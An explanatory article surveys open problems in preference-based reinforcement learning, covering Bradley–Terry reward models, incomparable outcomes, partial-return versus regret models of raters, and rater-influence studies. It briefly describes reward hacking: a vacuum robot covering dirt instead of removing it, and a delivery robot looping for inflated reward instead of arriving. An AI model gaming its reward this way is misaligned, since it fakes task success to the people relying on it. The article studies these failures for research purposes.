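# Open problems in preference-based reinforcement learning: hidden assumptions, missing definitions of optimality, and outcomes that cannot be ranked

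## Learning from comparisons instead of rewards

In conventional reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns how to behave from a numerical score for what it does. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons instead. A person, called the rater, watches two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, and an algorithm tries to infer what the rater wants from many such picks. Engineers have used this approach to train robots and, more recently, large language models.

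Most of these algorithms assume that a rater's answers all come from one hidden score, which ranks every possible outcome from worst to best. This assumption is convenient and often harmless, but many of the field's open questions stem from it. The easiest way to see why is to start with the version of the problem in which the score can be observed directly.

### Reinforcement learning with a reward

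Suppose a robot delivers parcels along a busy pavement. At each moment it is in some state (its position and speed, and where nearby pedestrians are) and it takes an action, such as braking or turning left. The next state depends on the action and partly on chance, because pedestrians move unpredictably. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions from depot to doorstep, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

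In the conventional setting, the robot also receives a reward after each action. The reward is a single number, such as a small negative number for every second that passes and a large negative number for a collision. The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its return. Designers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Because of chance, the same policy will produce different trajectories on different runs. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore look for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all the trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by their probabilities. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together are called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

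The return assigns a number to every trajectory, so any two trajectories can be ordered. It also assigns a number to every policy, which gives "the best policy" a meaning. Without the reward, we have neither this ordering nor this definition of the best policy.

### Taking the reward away

The rules of a board game supply the reward, but in other problems somebody usually has to invent it. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the difficulty with a chemotherapy simulation that Zhao and colleagues published in 2009. A higher monthly dose shrinks the simulated tumour but increases toxicity. To apply reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues had to choose four threshold values and eight utility scores, and they assigned the patient's death a value of −60. There is no medical reason to choose −60 over −600, and they noticed that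 the choice of numbers strongly influenced the results.

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists further difficulties. One is reward hacking, in which the agent collects the reward without doing the task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt instead of removing it. Another concerns events that the designer wants the agent to avoid no matter what. The natural reward for such an event is minus infinity, but standard algorithms can't handle infinite numbers, so the designer again has to pick a number like −60.

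Learning from comparisons spares the designer from inventing reward numbers. Wirth and colleagues define a Markov decision process with preferences as six items, (S, A, μ, δ, γ, ρ). The first five are the states, the actions, the probabilities of the possible starting states, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. The sixth, ρ, replaces the reward, and ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) is the probability that the rater prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂. It is a probability because raters make mistakes. The agent never observes ρ, only a finite set of answers drawn from it. None of the six items is a quantity for the agent to maximise, so the designer has to add one, and different designers have chosen different quantities.

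### The two-stage procedure

The usual method is to estimate a reward function from the rater's answers, then train a policy on that estimate. The idea is older, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made it work with large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and their version became the standard.

An untrained policy acts at random and produces some trajectories. The program cuts these into segments of one to two seconds and shows the rater two of them as video clips. The rater can pick the first, pick the second, call them equally good, or say they cannot compare the two. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, gave them a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and got an answer every three to five seconds on average. The program stores each pair with a weight of 1 on the clip the rater picked, or 0.5 on each if the rater called them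 equally good. If the rater cannot compare the clips, the program leaves the pair out of its database.

The first stage fits a reward model to these answers. The model is a neural network that takes an observation and an action and outputs a number, the predicted reward. Adding up the predicted rewards over a clip A gives the clip a score, U(A). To get from scores to answers, Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a statistics paper that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

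P(A ≻ B) = exp(U(A)) / [exp(U(A)) + exp(U(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)))]

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Suppose the network gives one clip a score of 3 and another a score of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater will choose the first clip is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap in points between two players to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

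The program then adjusts the network to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing the sum of a penalty computed for each pair, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's answer. If the rater chose the clip with the score of 3, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater chose the other one, it is about 1.31. The penalty for a tie is the average of the two, 0.81 here. It is lowest (0.69) when the scores are equal, so ties pull the two scores together. Christiano and colleagues also allow for carelessness by assuming that one answer in ten is a coin flip, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

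In the second stage, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted reward. In practice the two stages overlap. The rater keeps comparing new clips and the program keeps refitting the reward network as the policy trains, because an improving policy reaches situations that the early clips didn't cover. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all the comparisons at the beginning, the agent in the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on without end. They also trained several reward networks at once and asked the rater to compare the pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions differed most, but on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

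With 700 comparisons, agents on eight simulated robotics tasks performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 human comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better with human comparisons than with the game's own score, apparently because raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. In the most quoted result, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward for them, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

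The human-feedback results on the benchmark tasks come from single training runs, so the details deserve some caution. More importantly here, the experiments are weak evidence about raters whose aims conflict. The robotics tasks and Atari games all came with a numerical score, which Christiano and colleagues used to measure success, and even the backflip had one clear aim. A rater with one clear aim may well have something close to a single score in mind. The Bradley–Terry formula has nonetheless spread well beyond such cases. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, still name it as the most common choice in the literature.

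### Better, worse, equal, or none of these

Suppose that the delivery robot makes three runs over the same route.

| Run | Delivery time | Closest pass to a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| F (fast) | 4 minutes | 0.3 m |
| F-minus | 4.5 minutes | 0.3 m |
| S (safe) | 9 minutes | 1.5 m |

F is plainly better than F-minus, since it is half a minute quicker and passes no closer to anybody. Compared with S, F saves five minutes, but S leaves the pedestrian five times as much room, so a rater who cares about both may be unable to say which run was better. The same rater may also be unable to rank S and F-minus.

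Fürnkranz and colleagues describe such situations with one relation, "at least as good as", written ⪰. For any two runs A and B there are four possibilities:

- A is better than B (A ≻ B) if A ⪰ B holds and B ⪰ A does not.
- A is worse than B (A ≺ B) if B ⪰ A holds and A ⪰ B does not.
- The rater is indifferent between them (A ∼ B) if both hold.
- They are incomparable (A ⊥ B) if neither holds.

Incomparability is easy to mistake for a tie, and F-minus is in the example to keep them apart. If S and F were equally good, S would have to be better than F-minus, because F is. A rater who cannot rank S against F, and finds it no easier to rank S against F-minus, is therefore not reporting a tie. (Philosophers disagree about whether such a rater has found a real gap in the ranking or merely does not know the answer.)

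The relation ⪰ is a preorder if every outcome is at least as good as itself and the relation is transitive, meaning that A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C imply A ⪰ C. It is a total preorder if every pair of outcomes can be compared, and a partial preorder if some pairs may be incomparable. Papers in this field often call these "total orders" and "partial orders", although strictly an order has no ties between different outcomes.

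A single score always produces a total preorder. F and F-minus have different scores, so the score of S must differ from at least one of them, which places S above or below a run that the rater could not compare it with. Discarding the "cannot compare" answers does not help, because the reward model still outputs a score for S, extrapolated from the remaining answers.

Researchers classify these cases differently. Wirth and Fürnkranz use the four cases above in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a preliminary survey from 2013 with the same main title as the earlier paper. In the fuller 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues define two options as indifferent whenever the rater strictly prefers neither, which would make S and F a tie, but a page later they discuss incomparable pairs separately. Drago and colleagues return to four distinct answers.

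### The open problems as researchers have stated them

Of these problems, incomparability has been recognized the longest. Fürnkranz and colleagues allowed for it from the start, and they tested their approach on the chemotherapy simulation without the −60 reward. They ranked any treatment the patient survived above any the patient did not. Between two treatments the patient survived, one counted as at least as good as the other if its peak toxicity was no higher and its final tumour no larger. Using only these comparisons, they trained a dosing policy on 1,000 simulated patients. On 200 new ones, it had a lower death rate than any of four fixed doses. So an agent can learn from a partial order, at least in a small simulation where a program can measure both criteria. However, Fürnkranz and colleagues did not know under what conditions preferences between single actions are enough to rebuild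 a policy that is best overall. They also had no counterpart to the Bellman equation, the recursion that standard algorithms use to pass information about value between states.

In a 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues reported that no score-fitting method could produce a set of undominated policies (policies that no other policy beats on one objective while matching or beating them on the rest) when some outcomes are incomparable. They suggested learning a utility with several dimensions instead of a single number. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) repeat both points in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a review that first came out in 2022. Drago and colleagues cite that review for their remark that the field has only recently identified incomparability as an open problem. But the field recognized the problem earlier than this remark suggests, since it appears in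 the discussion section of the 2017 survey and the 2012 paper built its formal framework on partial orders.

Wirth and Fürnkranz wrote in 2013 that researchers had no common definition of a preference and no unifying framework for defining optimality. A total preorder over finitely many outcomes always has a best outcome, perhaps tied with others, but a partial preorder may have only a Pareto front, a set of outcomes that no other outcome beats. Even a complete ranking of trajectories doesn't determine which policy is better, because a policy produces a spread of trajectories, and Wirth and Fürnkranz list several competing rules for ranking policies from trajectories. The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues offers a general objective, which is to find a policy that complies as far as possible with the recorded preferences. But complying with one preference can mean violating another, so someone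 has to decide how much each counts. Every method they reviewed left this question unaddressed and weighted all preferences equally. They add that most of the publications did not state their assumptions.

Comparisons are also harder to interpret when the two clips start in different states. If one clip opens with the robot on an empty street and the other with the robot in a crowd outside a school, the rater's answer may reflect the street more than the driving. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories with different starting states, and Abdelkareem and colleagues still list a shared starting state among the field's limiting assumptions. Christiano and colleagues, however, had used clips that generally begin in different states and claimed that their algorithm overcomes the difficulty. Their trained agents did well, so the problem was probably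 tolerable on those tasks, but they did not separately test whether the reward model credits the policy for a lucky start.

Abdelkareem and colleagues also single out rater error. They draw on B-Pref, a benchmark that Lee, Smith and colleagues published in 2021, in which a program simulates the rater. The program uses a known reward and the Bradley–Terry formula to choose its answers, then flips some of them at random. The leading methods performed well when the simulated rater made no mistakes and much worse when it did. To represent incomparable pairs, B-Pref has the simulated rater skip a pair when the total reward in the segments falls below a threshold, which is an odd rule because two dull clips can trigger it. The conflict between F and S cannot arise in B-Pref because the simulated rater has only one reward.

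## What a single comparison says

Lee and colleagues programmed B-Pref's simulated rater to compare total rewards, but a human rater who sees two clips and a short instruction has to decide what "better" means. The algorithm receives only the choice, so its designer has to assume what the rater meant by "better". This assumption matters most when the rater sees only part of a run.

### Actions, states, trajectories and segments

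A designer can ask raters to compare two actions, two states, two complete trajectories or two segments. The choice determines how the work is divided between the rater and the algorithm. The table follows Wirth and colleagues, except for the row on segments.

| The rater compares | What the rater needs to know | What remains for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions in one state | How things will go after each action | Applying the answer to similar states |
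| Two states | How well the agent could do from each | Finding actions that lead to the better state |
| Two trajectories | Only what happened | Finding the steps that made the difference |
| Two segments | What happened, and perhaps what would come next | Finding those steps, and guessing whether the rater looked beyond the end of the clip |

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction and the rater says that turning left is better than going straight on. The rater may mean that the left-hand street is emptier for the next ten metres, or that it is the better route to the doorstep. A judgement about the route is easy to use, because an agent that takes the best long-term action in every state behaves optimally. A judgement about the next ten metres is hard to use, because it applies only at that junction and gives no way to weigh a small gain there against a large loss two streets later.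 Wirth and colleagues cite Knox and Stone (2012) and Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), who studied people advising a learning agent and found feedback about immediate merit difficult to use.

Long-term answers are also difficult to give, because the rater has to predict how the robot will drive after the turn. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced this prediction with a simulation. Their program tried each action from the same state, followed a given policy from there on, and compared the resulting trajectories. Each comparison therefore shows which action is better if the robot follows that policy afterward. An action that works well with a poor policy may not work well with a good one, so the program gathers new comparisons as the policy changes.

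Comparisons of states are ambiguous in the same way. "An empty street is better than a crowded one" may refer to how good each state is at that moment or to what can follow from it. If it refers to the moment, the comparison doesn't determine whether one visit to an excellent state is worth more than several visits to a good one. If it refers to what can follow, the agent should move to the best state it can reach next, which requires knowing where each action leads.

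In their 2013 survey, Wirth and Fürnkranz write all of these comparisons as one relation between sequences of state-action pairs. A comparison of actions relates two sequences of length one that share a state, (s, a₁) ≻ (s, a₂). A trajectory is a longer sequence that omits the final state because the agent has no action left to take there. A comparison of states becomes the set of comparisons (s₁, a₁) ≻ (s₂, a₂) for every action a₁ available in s₁ and every action a₂ available in s₂.

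On that definition, the robot on the empty street is better off even if it then drives into a lamp post. The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues uses a weaker condition: some action in s₁ must be better than every action in s₂. The 2013 definition suits judgements about the current situation, while the 2017 one is better suited to future prospects. A reader who sees s₁ ≻ s₂ in a paper therefore needs to check which definition applies.

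Complete trajectories are the least demanding for the rater, who can look at how each run turned out. But the algorithm then has to work out which of perhaps hundreds of actions explain the rater's preference, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Segments are a compromise. Abdelkareem and colleagues note that they take less effort to judge than full trajectories, and they also contain fewer actions that could explain the preference. But Wirth and Fürnkranz point out that a preference between two trajectories need not hold between pieces of them, because the missing steps also contributed to the result. A rater who sees only a piece has to decide whether to take the missing steps into account.

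### Partial return and regret

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) compares two accounts of how raters make this decision. In the standard account, which Christiano and colleagues used, the rater considers only the total reward collected within each clip. Knox and colleagues call this sum, Σ r(sₜ, aₜ), the partial return, and it replaces the score U in the Bradley–Terry formula.

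In the alternative account, the rater judges how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. This shortfall is the regret. To define it, let V\*(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s onwards, and let Q\*(s, a) be the highest expected return if the agent first takes action a. The regret of one step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), which is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps, and lower regret is better:

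regret(A) = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A)))]

When chance plays no part, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving

regret(A) = V\*(start) − [partial return(A) + V\*(end)]

In this form, the regret contains the partial return and the values of the clip's start and end states.

Suppose the robot moves on a grid, each step costs 1, and the doorstep is five steps away, so V\*(start) = −5. In one clip the robot takes two steps towards the doorstep, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard account predicts that the rater will pick each with probability 0.5. The first clip ends three steps from the doorstep, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Most people would surely pick the first clip, and the regret account predicts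 that the rater will do so with probability 0.98.

The two accounts can also imply opposite preferences between clips. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall, ending just before the crash, and another in which a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape is the only penalty in either clip, so the partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash.

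The partial-return and regret accounts differ further when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that has equal chances of losing 10 and winning some amount w. The gamble is worth taking if w is 11 but not if w is 9. A rater who never errs and judges by partial return ranks a winning gamble above the safe action and the safe action above a losing gamble in both cases, so the answers are the same whether or not the agent should gamble. (Occasional errors would help, because under the Bradley–Terry formula the error rate depends on the size of the difference in return.) A rater who judges by regret gives different answers in the two cases. But when w is 11, this rater ranks even a losing gamble above the safe action, because gambling was the right decision. Many people would rank those two the other way, and Knox and colleagues suspect that raters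 can judge by either measure, depending on their training and on the question shown in the interface.

The two accounts give identical predictions if both runs start in the same state and continue to the end of the task, and chance plays no part. Their predictions can differ when the designer cuts runs into clips to save the rater's time.

### How people answered

Knox and colleagues tested the accounts on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. The instructions gave the rewards in dollars: a step cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, coins added $1, roadblocks subtracted $1, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, and could choose either clip, "same" or "can't tell". Dropping the "can't tell" answers and the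 workers who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

Each account was scored with the logarithmic penalty that reward models are trained to minimize. The average penalty per answer was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. This means the partial-return formula typically gave the recorded answer a probability of about 0.54, and the regret formula about 0.57. Regret describes these raters better, but neither formula predicts individual answers well.

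In a second, more direct test, Knox and colleagues took pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by a fixed amount and checked whether the workers' answers still depended on how much each clip had improved the van's position. The answers did, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. So the workers were paying attention to something besides the reward inside the clip.

Knox and colleagues divided the data into training sets and learned a reward function from each. With roughly 20 to 90 answers per set, the regret formula led to a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both formulas always led to one. This comparison gave partial return an advantage, since they had collected part of the data solely to help it. Without that part, the partial-return policy did worse than driving at random.

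The result comes from one small grid without chance events, and the experimenters had told everyone the exact rewards. The regret account also requires raters to recognize good behaviour. Knox and colleagues made optimal routes hard to spot to test this requirement, but routes on a delivery grid are still much easier to judge than the movements of a surgical robot. Regret is also harder to compute, since V\* depends on the reward function the program is trying to learn. Recomputing V\* after every adjustment to that function would mean solving the whole task again, so Knox and colleagues approximated it by checking how well a stored collection of policies would do under each new reward function.

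### Clips that start in different states

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a third account. A person comparing two pieces of a chess game will look at the final positions and imagine how play would continue, so the paper adds the rater's estimate of what will follow to the reward in the clip and calls the total the bootstrapped return. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) writes it as the sum of r(sₜ) over the clip plus V(end), where V represents the rater's expectations. Those expectations may be wrong, and V need not describe optimal behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy argue that an algorithm can still use the choices to recover both the reward, which reflects what the rater wants, and the expectations, which reflect what the rater believes.

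If the rater's expectations happen to be accurate and optimal, and chance plays no part, the bootstrapped return differs from regret only in that it ignores the value of the starting state. The starting value cancels when both clips begin in the same place. When they begin in different places, the three accounts can give three different predictions, as in this pair of two-step clips on the grid:

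| Clip | Steps to doorstep, start → end | Partial return | Bootstrapped return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot steps back and forth near the doorstep | 2 → 2 | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| Robot drives straight towards a distant doorstep | 9 → 7 | −2 | −9 | 0 |

Partial return predicts that the rater is equally likely to pick either robot. Bootstrapped return gives a 0.993 probability that the rater will pick the robot near the doorstep, although that robot achieved nothing. Regret gives a 0.88 probability that the rater will pick the robot that drove well.

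When compared trajectories start in different states, a rater's preference can reflect the starting state rather than the agent's actions. If raters reward a lucky start and the algorithm attributes their preference to the driving, it learns to favor that driving, even if the agent only moved back and forth. Wirth and Fürnkranz avoid this problem by assuming that every trajectory starts in the same state. For tasks with several starting states, they add an artificial first state that leads to one of the real ones at random. This satisfies the assumption, but raters still see clips that begin differently.

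The regret formula is a more substantial remedy because it subtracts the value of the starting state. This makes it a step towards the algorithm that Wirth and colleagues could not find in 2017. It works only if the program can estimate that value and raters make the same correction in their heads. We can't tell from the Mechanical Turk data whether raters do this, because the test of the van's position combined the start and end values into one number.

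### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods based on partial return work even if partial return describes raters poorly. Both formulas add up some quantity over the steps of each clip and convert the difference between the two sums into a probability. The program fits that quantity to the raters' answers, and nothing in the data identifies it as a reward. If raters judge by regret, the program estimates the optimal advantage, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is the negative of a step's regret. On the grid, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the doorstep and −2 for a step away.

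If the advantage estimates are perfect, the mistake does no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0. If the program treats advantages as rewards, the best achievable total from any state is therefore 0, and the agent achieves it only by taking the best action every time. The optimal policies are the same as under the true reward. Training is faster because each action's advantage already accounts for its long-term consequences. The agent could even skip reinforcement learning and choose the action with the highest advantage.

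The trouble comes from estimation errors, particularly an error that adds the same constant to every step. Comparing two clips of equal length cannot reveal this error, because it leaves the difference between them unchanged. Suppose the program's estimates are all too high by 2, so that a step towards the doorstep counts as 2 and a step away as 0. A robot that treats these numbers as rewards can collect 2 on every round trip by stepping back and forth, so it has no reason to arrive. If the estimates are too low, every step counts as negative, and the robot may hurry to finish by any route, including a bad one.

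Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid tasks, using simulated raters who judged by regret. They compared an agent that treated the learned numbers as rewards with one that took the action with the highest number. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, Knox and colleagues correctly predicted which would do better, based on whether a loop could earn a positive total and whether the best policy ever finishes the task. They reduced the error, but did not eliminate it, by adding steps after the end of the task in which the agent sits still and earns 0. They also suggest that the problem may partly explain why many researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, make every episode the same length, which leaves the agent nothing to gain by finishing early or late.

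The same paper applies the argument to language models. When raters compare two responses to a prompt, each response is a segment of length one. Even for chatbots that hold long conversations, developers usually then train the model as if each response had no later consequences, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Knox and colleagues find no stated justification for this. If raters judge by regret, no justification is needed, because their answers already account for the rest of the conversation. However, the paper has no data on whether people who rate chatbot responses think that far ahead.

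### Fitting the rater to the formula

Designers can also try to change how raters answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways to do this on the delivery grid. As before, participants first learned the true rewards.

In the first experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or its regret, and nobody told them to use the number. In both cases, their answers became more consistent with the corresponding formula (p < 0.01, with about 40 people in each group). This shows that raters can be influenced, but a designer who could display those numbers would already know the reward.

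In the second experiment, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it. Both kinds of training worked, with ten people per group (p < 0.01). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new participants on the delivery grid and tested them on a different one with a spaceship and new rewards. Only the partial-return training carried over. The researchers suspect fatigue, since people trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating. Regret training also had less room for improvement, because untrained participants already followed the regret formula more closely than trained participants followed partial return.

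The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people per group. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but not significantly. Another version used a grid with tunnels that sent the van to random places, and asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" This question was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, including by luck, but its only significant effect was to move answers towards regret, which discounts luck. Wording affects answers, but designers can't yet reliably predict how.

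Closer agreement with the formula did not guarantee a better reward function either. Participants trained on partial return followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their answers led to near-optimal driving less often than those learned from untrained participants' answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out. The learned rewards did improve in most of the other conditions, although the researchers judged this by inspecting performance curves, not by a statistical test.

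An obvious objection is that this fits the person to the model. Predicting what people choose is normally some evidence for a formula, but if the designer has trained people to follow the formula, a good fit shows only that the training worked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes the objection more precise by listing marks of a genuine preference, including consistency over time and across equivalent wordings. A preference that changes with the phrasing of the question looks more like something the rater constructed on the spot.

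Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change how the rater expresses the underlying reward, not the reward itself. They add that even with a perfect description of how people choose, a designer might want answers in a form that is easier to learn from. The reply is convincing for the wording experiment, because "better immediate outcomes" and "better decision-making" are different questions, and a rater with perfectly stable values should sometimes answer them differently. The designer could ask both. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that answers about outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while answers about decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

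But the experiments cannot show that the rater's values stay fixed outside the laboratory, because participants used a reward that the experimenters had set in dollars. Someone comparing the fast delivery run with the safe one has no such figure, and may decide how much a pedestrian's space matters only while answering. A question about "immediate outcomes" could then influence the value judgement itself.

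### The answers a rater can give

The answer options on the screen also limit what a comparison can record. The previous section described three delivery runs: F (fast but close to a pedestrian), F-minus (slightly slower than F but otherwise the same) and S (slow but safe). The table shows how a rater who prefers F to F-minus but cannot rank S against F would probably answer in each format.

| Options on offer | F against F-minus | S against F |
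|---|---|---|
| One or the other | F | Either, more or less arbitrarily |
| One, the other, or equal | F | "Equal", for want of anything better |
| Graded scale | F slightly better | "About the same", for the same reason |
| One, the other, equal, or cannot compare | F | "Cannot compare" |

A rater who is forced to choose gives an answer even when they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* calls such answers non-attitudes and argues that they carry no information about what the rater values. The stored data don't distinguish these arbitrary clicks from firm preferences. Adding a tie option lets indifferent raters report their indifference, but raters who cannot compare the runs also choose it, and the algorithm will then move the scores of S and F closer together. The later discussion of near-ties covers statistical models that predict how often indifferent raters choose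 a tie.

Graded scales are meant to record how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) lists several versions. Wilde and colleagues gave raters a slider from −1 to 1 and assumed that its position is proportional to the difference in reward. Jansen and colleagues asked for a strength label with each comparison. Papadimitriou and Brown had people sort items into tiers such as good, acceptable and dangerous, then state how far apart the tiers are. *ResponseRank* estimates strength from information recorded alongside ordinary answers, so raters do no extra work and existing datasets can be used.

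It is less clear that people can accurately report how strong their preferences are. Wirth and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a numerical rating contains more information than a choice, but that raters may not be able to supply that information reliably. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some evidence. Its participants compared pairs of language-model responses on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten of them repeated their judgements three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had originally called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

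The stronger answers were more stable, so the grades carried information that a forced choice would have lost by recording strong and weak preferences identically. Even so, about a quarter of the strong preferences had changed three days later, though some of these may have only softened to "about the same", which also counted as a change. In response, the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" answers. This gives cleaner data but removes the close calls, where a reward model most needs checking. The study also sampled only ten people and did not ask them to judge the same pairs in a different format.

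It is also hard to tell whether richer answers improve the trained agent. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a method that lets raters express weak preferences by answering with any value between 0 and 1. They report that it outperformed the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, but the method also trained a second model to imitate the rater and supply extra answers, which may have caused the improvement. Wirth and colleagues mention experiments by Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) in which a mixture of comparisons and numerical ratings improved performance, but they ask for more tests with human participants before anyone relies on the result.

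Only the format in the table with a "cannot compare" option can record what the rater thinks about S and F. Christiano and colleagues discarded such answers, as did both delivery-grid studies. Discarding them loses little information in the delivery grid, because every clip there has a definite dollar value. A participant who answered "can't tell" couldn't work out the answer, but would have with more time or a calculator. A rater who declines to rank S against F, however, may know everything about both runs. If raters use the same button in both situations, the designer cannot tell them apart afterwards, and an algorithm that learns from "cannot compare" answers will treat a rater's confusion as evidence of a real conflict between speed and safety.

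## The assumptions behind one score per trajectory

Whatever a rater meant by "F is better than S", the training program receives it as one label among thousands and has to turn those labels into scores, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula rests on five premises:

- The rater can compare every pair, even if the answer is sometimes a tie.
- One number per trajectory captures everything that affects the choice.
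- The chance of a wrong answer depends only on the difference between the two numbers.
- The other options on offer make no difference to the choice.
- All the labels come from one coherent set of preferences.

A program can fit the formula to almost any set of labels, so a fitted score is no evidence that these premises hold.

### Where the formula comes from

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out what a designer must assume for the formula to be correct. It assumes that every chatbot response has a fixed true utility. Each rater misjudges that utility by some personal bias, then picks the response that looks better, with no further randomness. It also assumes that the difference between a rater's biases on the two responses varies across raters according to a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve), which is the same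 for every pair of responses.

Suppose A's utility exceeds B's by 1. Raters then prefer B only if their biases favour it by more than 1. If the biases follow a standard logistic distribution, 27% of raters prefer B and 73% prefer A, which matches the Bradley–Terry formula for a difference of 1. If the biases follow a normal distribution, the result is a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

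Sun and colleagues add that the same formula follows if the randomness lies in each comparison rather than in the raters. A probability of 0.73 can therefore mean that raters disagree, with 73 in 100 always choosing A, or that each rater is inconsistent and chooses A 73 times in 100.

The fixed utilities also require the first premise, that raters can compare every pair. Economists call this the completeness axiom. Drago and colleagues point out that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who included the axiom in their theory of utility, had doubts about it.

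### Fitting one number to three runs

The formula has a consequence that a designer can check without knowing any utilities. The odds of choosing A over B are exp(U(A) − U(B)), so odds multiply:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

Now suppose raters compare the three delivery runs and give 100 answers for each pair. They split 50/50 on F against S and 50/50 on S against F-minus, but prefer F to F-minus 95 times in 100. The first two results have odds of 1, so the formula requires odds of 1 × 1 = 1 for F over F-minus. The observed odds are 19 to 1, so no assignment of scores can reproduce these answers.

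The program will still find the best compromise. At the best fit, the formula's predicted number of wins for each run equals the actual number. F won 50 comparisons against S and 95 against F-minus, which makes 145 out of 200. The data are symmetrical, so S ends up halfway between the other two. If F is x above S, it is 2x above F-minus, and x has to satisfy

1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) + 1 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ) = 1.45

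The solution is x ≈ 0.66.

| Comparison | Raters' answers | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| F over S | 50% | 66% |
| S over F-minus | 50% | 66% |
| F over F-minus | 95% | 79% |

The fit is wrong about all three pairs, and more answers in the same proportions would not improve it. An agent that maximizes these scores will choose the fast run over the safe one, although the raters showed no preference between them. F scores higher than S only because raters preferred F to F-minus. Suppose the program had shown raters S-minus (9.5 minutes, 1.5 m) instead of F-minus, and they had preferred S to S-minus 95% of the time. The same arithmetic would then put S 0.66 above F. The robot would therefore learn to favour speed or distance depending on which inferior run was in the data.

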